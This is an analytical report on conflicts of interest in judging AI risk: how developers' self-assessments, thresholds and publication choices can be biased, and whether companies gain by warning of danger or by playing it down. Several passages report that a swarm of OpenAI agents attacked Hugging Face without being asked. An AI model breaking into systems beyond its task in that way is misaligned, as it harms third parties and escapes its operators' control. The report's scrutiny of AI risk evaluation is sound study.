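# Conflicts of interest in the assessment of AI risk

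## What a conflict of interest is and how it can affect a risk assessment

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or standing, could sway a judgment that ought to serve a primary one, such as accuracy. Such conflicts are common in judgments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also publish much of what the public knows about how dangerous those models are. Governments are supposed to regulate the industry but also want it to grow. Charities that warn of catastrophe use those warnings to raise money, and commentators attract audiences by raising alarm or by mocking it. Each of these is an interested source, meaning a person or organisation that gains or loses depending on whether others believe its statements about risk.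 Critics accuse such sources of amplifying danger (presenting it as greater than the evidence supports) or minimising it (presenting it as smaller), and some companies face both accusations at once.

### The definition and its disputed edge

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in an article for doctors, *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). In a conflict of interest, judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick (2003), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant, in which a set of circumstances "creates a risk"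 of undue influence rather than tending to produce it (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

Both versions describe a situation, not wrongdoing. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company has a conflict from that day, even if she never prescribes its drugs. The committee held that a conflict exists whether or not the interest influences anyone, and that finding one is a judgment about the circumstances, not the person. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, explains why the rules don't examine motives. Doing so would be intrusive, outsiders could almost never reach a confident answer, and decision-makers do not always know their own motives. Thompson also argues that most people who depend on a decision cannot judge it, and that the few who can may be able to only after the damage is done. This is a reply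 to the common objection that people should be judged on their decisions, not their finances.

Most secondary interests are legitimate. Thompson lists money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues, and he objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count, not because it corrupts more. Institutions also have secondary interests. For example, a laboratory whose reputation depends on being careful has a reason to find that it was careful.

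Scholars disagree about whether beliefs should count as conflicts of interest. In 2005 a Scottish judge, deciding a lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco, found the company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016) take the opposite view in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. On their account, a true conflict is one that a person could in principle get rid of, as she can sell shares but cannot undo her training. It also biases judgment in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. And its influence can spread well beyond one person, as a sponsor's money does. They also have a practical worry, because an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration found that each recusal over an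 "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, and that no expert had to step aside for supporting a drug.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, disagree. They argue that reputation and status may motivate people more strongly than money does, and that these motives are often hard to separate from financial ones. They also doubt that anyone can rank interests in advance, which is a problem for a definition that depends on "primary" and "secondary" interests. This doubt is partly justified for companies, because their managers owe duties to shareholders. But when a company publishes a risk assessment for the public to rely on, accuracy is the primary interest in that assessment, whatever the company's other purposes.

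The dispute matters for AI because many people who warn of extinction, or dismiss the risk, do so out of conviction. A belief that AI will probably end humanity, or that it is ordinary software, can bias an estimate just as a share option can, and a reader may fairly take it into account. In this report, such a belief becomes a conflict of interest when a job, a grant or an audience depends on it. A salary from an organisation that raises money to prevent extinction would fairly easily meet Bero and Grundy's tests for a conflict of interest, because the employee could leave and the direction of the salary's influence is clear.

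### Three claims that do not follow from one another

In public arguments about AI, people tend to conflate the claims that a source has an interest, that this interest has changed its assessment, and that the assessment is wrong.

An engineer who holds shares in her employer might test its new model and report that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. Her shareholding shows that she has an interest, but not that the interest influenced her, since a colleague with no shares might read the same results the same way. If it did influence her, she might have accepted a borderline result that she would otherwise have sent back for another test. Her report would then be biased, but it could still be correct, because the second test might have supported the same conclusion.

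Each of these claims needs different evidence. A register of shareholdings can settle whether an assessor has an interest. Showing that the interest influenced her assessment requires a comparison, either with assessors who have no stake or with the same people before and after their stake changed. Medical researchers have made many such comparisons, and Bero and Grundy report that industry funding biases results towards the sponsor even in studies with sound methods. Whether the report is wrong depends on the model, so checking it requires evidence about the model rather than about anyone's finances. In much of the argument over AI companies' motives, people offer proof of an interest as proof of an error. Companies also often make the opposite mistake, citing an assessment that turned out to be right as if that showed there was no conflict of interest.

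### What an AI risk assessment is, and who makes one

An AI risk assessment is a judgment of how likely some harm from AI is and how bad it would be, and usually also of whether the precautions are good enough. The harms range from familiar ones such as fraud to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

The most detailed assessments come from the AI companies themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework, a corporate policy that typically specifies which abilities in a model would be dangerous and what the company will do about them. Companies also publish a system card when they release a model, and some publish risk reports that assess the dangers of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a series of linked, numbered claims.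 One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) is "very unlikely". The report includes a list of limitations and Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer.

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models too, though their access may depend on the companies' consent. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British rules. Nonprofits also evaluate models. METR (2026), for example, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, without payment, using remote access to the model and some information from the company. Other assessments are probability estimates,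 which are easy to quote but very hard to check. Some come from surveys of researchers, and others are individual forecasts of catastrophe by well-known scientists or executives.

AI risk assessments are more open to influence than, say, drug trials, for two reasons. First, AI firms hold most of the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) observes that in technology, unlike most fields of global importance, the industry that might face regulation generates and controls the evidence for it. Second, the gravest harms have no track record. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, whereas a weather forecaster's bias towards sunshine shows up in her scores within months.

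The National Academies' committee proposed six factors for judging how severe a conflict is: the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the assessor's discretion, the value of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences, and the assessor's accountability to others. When a frontier AI company judges its own best model, the conflict is severe by nearly all of them. The model may account for much of the company's value, and the developer and the assessor are the same company. The committee thought that standard methods limit the room for bias, but hardly any exist yet for assessing AI risk.

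### How an interest can act without anyone lying

When a company finishes training a model, its own policy may require expensive safeguards before sale if the model can do the work of a rare weapons expert. Someone must then decide whether the model can do that work. The clearest real example of such a rule was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since replaced. The company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stricter safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, recounts the earlier promise behind this rule, which was that Anthropic would pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time.

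Safeguards take engineers' time and can also reduce revenue, because filters that catch dangerous requests also turn away honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some benign uses. A company therefore has a financial incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold that requires safeguards. In other decisions, the financial incentive may be to find a model dangerous, since a dangerous model is also an impressive one. That incentive could influence an assessment through the same channels.

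A company can influence an assessment of its model by choosing which questions to ask. Asking what a trained biologist could do with the model in three months is more likely to reveal a problem than asking whether it can give a novice a working recipe for a biological weapon in an afternoon. Outside evaluators may be unable to examine some questions at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. A company may also discourage its own staff from researching a question. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against gathering data on children who used its virtual-reality devices. Meta has defended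 any deletion of such data as protecting minors' privacy.

The company also wrote the threshold. In the September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Two honest people could disagree widely about what counts as replacing such talent. The company can also revise its thresholds, and the August risk report lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a revision may simply correct a crude first attempt, but a company has a conflict of interest when it revises a threshold that its own models are approaching, however good its reasons.

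What counts as enough evidence to require safeguards depends largely on the burden of proof. If a company must apply safeguards unless it can rule out a danger, uncertainty obliges it to act, whereas if it must apply them only after finding the danger, it can remain uncertain and do nothing. This difference matters in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but attached a caveat about confidently ruling it out.

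Standards of proof can also differ between evidence of benefit and evidence of harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. Its researchers accepted a loose test of statistical significance (p below 0.1) when they measured benefits to users' well-being. Joint studies with academics on possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. One of these studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Either standard is defensible on its own, but even the corrected result would have passed the looser test.

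This can happen without anyone planning it. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, so that a person reaches the conclusion she wanted by steps that each seem sound to her. In the company's laboratory, this might mean only that the team reruns a test that shows danger, in case something went wrong, but does not rerun a test that shows none.

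The company then decides what to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company did veto a review, the public would be unlikely to hear of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the wider point in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

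A conflict of interest can also affect the wording of a risk assessment, because many assessments state their conclusion as an adjective. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card's summary attaches no number to either word, so its readers cannot tell whether the risk rose by half or tenfold. The company may also get to edit an outside assessor's wording. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained of being "gaslit" about one of the threat models in that model's system card. His complaint shows that a close reader was unpersuaded, but it does not by itself show that he was right.

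The change from "very low" to "low" goes against the company's apparent interest, but it is only a statement, which is easy to make insincerely. A costly signal is an act that is more believable than words because someone insincere would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. If the company in the example put the expensive safeguards on a model it had judged to be under the threshold, that could be a costly signal, provided the safeguards really did reduce its sales and did not bring it some other benefit, such as a regulator's goodwill.

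The company picks the people who make all of these choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a firm funds scientists whose honest views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Makers of heart-rhythm drugs, for example, funded researchers whose methods tended to find the drugs safe, and those researchers rose in the field. In the AI company, staff who think the threshold is reckless may resign, and others like them may never apply. Those who remain sincerely agree with one another, and their agreement looks like evidence that they are right. The same process can leave an organisation founded to warn about AI with staff who lean towards alarm.

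Outside assessors can also have a career interest in the company they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the disclosure checklist of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Evaluators use it to disclose whether anyone working on an evaluation also currently works for the company under study or a direct competitor. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it truthfully answered no, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

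## The view that AI companies gain by warning of danger

Many critics say AI companies profit when people fear their products, unlike tobacco companies, which spent decades telling the public that the evidence against cigarettes was weak. These critics come from both the left and the right. Some think fear advertises the product, others that it brings in regulation that shuts out rivals, and others that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing.

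The accusation dates back at least to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version because people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. It released the full model that November. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of more powerful systems, and Musk started his own AI company within months. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

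### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had helped to train models there and, before that, at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The report also said that sceptics see such warnings as a way of making AI products seem all-powerful, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

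Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for preventing it, Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the 10% is a personal belief and not a measurement, and attributed the thread's reach to agreement from people who still work at the companies. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post reached 6 million views, while Coxon's had reached 169 million by 13 September.

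On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without being asked to. Pacing, he wrote, did not mean halting model training. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

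Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that rival chief executives backed Amodei the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and paddo concluded that the two men agreed only about the diagnosis.

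President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, asked why the companies needed the government's approval to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the question as exposing the companies. Two days later Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). According to paddo, sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had run an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread went up, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes. This looks like an ordinary press embargo and suggests that Coxon or his allies prepared the publicity. It is not evidence that Anthropic did, and Coxon had accused Anthropic by name.

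Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet who wants more regulation, made a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (17 September 2026). He wrote that he believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but he described the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and said the company would revise them whenever they got in its way.

### Alarm as advertising

On this view, warnings of danger help AI companies because people assume that a dangerous technology must be powerful, and therefore valuable. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had made the same point about investors in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writing that a technology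 that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Marx (2026) likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents generate press coverage and impress potential investors.

Critics often call such talk criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 blog post and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly complaining about outside critics who take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into warnings. A professor who warns that an app can control its users' minds, for instance, is repeating what the app's maker would like advertisers to think. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) extends the word to people inside the industry, including Coxon and Hubinger. Seymour doesn't doubt their good faith, and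 the argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because an honest warning can advertise a product as well as a cynical one. Serazio also says the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not".

Warnings of danger work as advertising only if the audience believes them and treats the danger as a sign of useful ability, and if the customers and capital they attract outweigh those they scare away. It is doubtful that customers treat danger as a sign of usefulness. A model can be dangerous because it is very capable, for example at finding flaws in software, or because it does things that nobody asked for, and only the capability helps to sell it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed both, but a customer who wants software to answer emails has little use for a system that breaks into other companies' computers in the process. A company that warned mainly to sell its models would therefore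 talk at length about what they can do and say little about its failure to control them. Hubinger did the reverse when he admitted that Anthropic had no adequate plan.

Serazio's own research also counts against the idea that fear sells AI to customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes that include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies advertise help with book clubs and children's fan letters. He calls AI "deeply unpopular", and talk of extinction seems unlikely to make it more popular.

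The argument is stronger when applied to investors, who are paying for a share of a future market. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. A market that large is plausible only if AI can do a large part of the world's work, and a technology that could do so might well be dangerous. A warning of catastrophe and a pitch to investors can therefore rest on the same premise about AI's future abilities.

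If companies warn of danger to impress investors, their warnings should cluster around funding rounds. The alarm of September 2026 fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because frontier companies raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to a round. Serazio also observes that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the open letter of 2023, but that money also followed the success of ChatGPT, which seems a likelier cause. Showing that alarm brought in money would require comparing companies that warn with similar companies that do not.

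Ng suggests that people can become alarmist without planning to. He says he has seen people start with mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise, and grow more alarmist over time, partly because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. This is plausible, though it would apply equally to someone who won an audience by mocking the danger. Ng also says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

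The science writer Philip Ball thinks that alarm also gives the industry authority. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by presenting themselves as the only people clever enough to understand what they have made. He complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. That criticism is fair, since training a model does not make anyone an expert on how societies collapse. But the article's subtitle calls the destruction of humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", which is doubtful given Ball's own account of the warnings. He traces them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and to Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling an AI model.

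Seymour argues separately that the danger is unreal. He writes that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that alarmed researchers describe its regular behaviour as a goal and then mistakenly treat that goal as a cause. This argument is at least about the model rather than anyone's finances, but it is less reassuring than Seymour suggests, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems whether or not they had goals in his sense.

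### Alarm as a route to favourable regulation

Economists have long suspected that companies like some of the rules that bind them. In 1971 George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He thought the things an industry would want from the state included barriers against new rivals and curbs on substitutes for its product. Regulation shaped to serve the firms it governs is known as regulatory capture.

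Bruce Yandle, another economist, added a theory in 1983 about the coalitions behind such rules. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because legal shops had to close. The two groups did not have to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere and even right about alcohol. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the law protected them from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has a financial interest too.

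The theory depends on compliance costs that do not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose a rule requires tests, audits and legal work that cost every company $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for one with $20 million. If both normally keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.99 billion, while the small one goes from a $4 million profit to a $6 million loss and probably closes. At the same margin, the large company needs $50 million in additional sales to recover its $10 million. If ten such small firms closed, they would leave behind $200 million in sales, and the large company would profit from the rule overall if it won more than a quarter of them.

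The calculation changes if small firms are exempt. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), Amodei proposed in June 2026 that outside testing be mandatory only for frontier models above a threshold of computing power, and that the government be able to block unsafe releases. A company with $20 million in revenue could rarely afford to train such a model, so it would usually pay nothing. Larger rivals would pay, but for a company with $500 million in revenue, the $10 million cost is 2% of revenue, which is twenty times the leader's share but unlikely to close the business. Such a threshold removes most of the case that the rule would wipe out start-ups, at least while the threshold stays high.

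Regulatory capture could still work by restricting substitutes. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and The Batch published Ng's charge that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden these competitors. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports a similar accusation from July 2026. Sacks said that calling Chinese open-weight models tainted by intellectual property theft would deter American developers from building on them, and that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition". He gave the example of Cursor, a coding start-up that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A company that sells access to its own model gains if customers have no free alternative. But open-weight models also raise a safety problem, because developers cannot withdraw them once people have copies, so a company worried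 about misuse would also have reason to want limits on them.

A company can also gain if the law requires what it already does. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require all AI companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. He contrasts this with a proposal from Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency enforce rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. If Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, we would expect it to support the audits and resist the liability. Doescher (2026) adds a financial reason for suspicion in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that Anthropic cannot afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

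The most serious form of the charge concerns Amodei's proposal that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because their customers then pay more for worse products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece in The Patriot Post, objects: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." An agreed slowdown could save each company part of the cost of racing the others. It might also preserve their ranking, which would favor Anthropic if, as Karpf judges, it is currently winning. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

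Sacks asks why a company that wants to slow down doesn't simply do so. A reasonable answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, and if the danger comes from the whole industry, it removes only its own contribution. A company that sincerely feared the race would therefore ask for a common limit, but so would a company that wanted a cartel. An outsider can infer very little about the company's motive from the request itself and more from its terms, particularly whether the company accepts a limit that would hurt its business more than its rivals'.

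The capture argument also does not settle what governments should do. Sacks uses it to oppose new regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares the suspicion but calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, and concludes that someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI should write them. Noah's conclusion follows more directly. If a company drafted a rule for its own benefit, that is a reason to redraft it, but it does not show whether the danger is real enough to need a rule.

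### Alarm as a distraction from present harms

Some critics think that AI companies benefit from warnings of extinction because these draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and pollution. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The September alarm revived the argument. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI in warfare. Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

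Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, gives a fuller account in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, he writes, whereas AI executives answer it by pointing to a larger harm in the future. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that mainly addressed documented problems such as discrimination. He argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only people able to control their creations. His main evidence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says she pushed to weaken much of the Act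 a few months later.

The speech shows that the companies' framing had reached a powerful politician, but the rest of the chronology is less convincing. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, including its rules on discrimination and other present harms and additional duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission published its main proposal to loosen and delay the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. By then European governments had many other reasons to want lighter rules, including worries about competitiveness. Kayser-Bril also remarks that the nuclear industry has always minimised the risk of catastrophe, which he offers as a sign of how novel the AI companies' strategy is. It may equally suggest that companies seldom gain by frightening people about their products.

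Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether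 AI was capable of causing various outcomes. The second and third experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

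One result does suggest that warnings of existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is not enough reason to dismiss the finding. But the third experiment, which was larger, repeated the question and found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction (0.11 points higher). Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

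The survey experiments are good evidence of how a handful of headlines affects people's stated concern shortly afterwards, but they cannot show what years of repeated alarm do. The critics are mostly worried about distraction in institutions, where attention is limited. A survey participant can raise her concern about extinction without lowering her concern about discrimination, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a regulator has a fixed number of staff, so more time on one subject leaves less for others. To test distraction among lawmakers, researchers could count the hearings, amendments and enforcement actions on present harms before and after a surge of alarm, and compare the counts with those from a legislature that the surge did not reach.

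The House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warning shows both that legislators thought distraction possible and that they were on guard against it.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a reason to find out what works but may also bias them towards a particular answer. The paper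 predates Coxon's resignation, though 169 million views in five days do not amount to sustained mobilisation.

### Where the explanations conflict

These explanations, which critics often treat as one, depend on different conditions. Alarm works as advertising if it impresses investors or customers, even if no government acts. Regulatory capture requires governments to adopt rules that hurt rivals more than the company that asked for them. A company that wants to distract governments from present harms needs them to worry about the future without passing rules that burden it much now. The same company could therefore hardly use one warning both to obtain strict rules and to avoid them, unless the rules it wants are strict only for other companies.

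Warnings that help sell a product may also lead to rules that limit it. Fortune reported that the day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders cited "the very people building this technology" in support of a bill he planned to introduce, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause would not obviously suit a company about to sell shares on the promise of rapid growth. The advertising explanation requires that the companies either did not expect such a bill or were confident it would fail, while the capture explanation requires that they expected to steer Congress towards something milder.

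A company's behaviour is not evidence that it gains by warning of danger if critics change their explanation to fit whatever it does. They could say that the company is seeking regulatory capture if it asks for regulation, that its earlier warnings were only hype if it opposes regulation, and that it is distracting everyone if it calls for research on distant risks. Critics can avoid this problem by choosing one explanation and saying in advance what would count against it.

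In the days after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected the pacing proposal, and by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended it against him, according to Grech, who calls this cowardice. If they had backed pacing to get a rule that would shut out competitors, they had good reason to keep pressing for it. Their silence fits somewhat better with wanting only the credit for sounding responsible. But three days is a short time, and a sincere executive might also hesitate to quarrel in public with a president who can hurt his company.

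## The view that AI companies gain by playing danger down

Other critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies profit by reassuring people. The motive they allege is an ordinary one, because companies in most industries would rather customers and regulators didn't worry about their products.

Admitting a danger can hurt a company. People who sue for negligence usually have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which is much easier if they have an internal memo in which employees predicted it. An admission also gives legislators a reason to act, and may oblige the company to delay a release under its own safety policy. Cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, may buy from someone else. A company can avoid most of this by not testing for the danger, because it then has no results to disclose.

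The financial incentive to play danger down is strongest for the worst harms, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that a delay costing $2 billion would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But the shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion, so they are $1 billion better off if the company releases the model at once. They would also gain if regulators believed the chance was one in a million, because the expected damage would then be $10 million and regulators would have no reason to demand a $2 billion delay. The calculation leaves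 out the managers' own lives, so it applies better to a large but survivable disaster than to extinction.

### What the tobacco and oil companies knew

Critics who hold this view usually compare AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature for his employer and found that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American manufacturers placed an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into the question. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a 1969 internal memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public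 about smoking and health.

The oil company Exxon also knew more than it told the public. Its scientists began warning managers in 1977 that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes later compared the scientists' projections from 1977 to 2003 with what happened, and judged 63% to 83% of them accurate. Yet in 1997 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that waiting twenty years to act would probably make no significant difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

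In both industries, companies could delay regulation by saying that more research was needed. That is nearly always true and so hard to rebut, and the companies never had to specify how much evidence would be enough. They also didn't have to win the argument, because they could keep selling their products while it continued. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty", as Hiscott (2025) recounts in *Smokescreen*.

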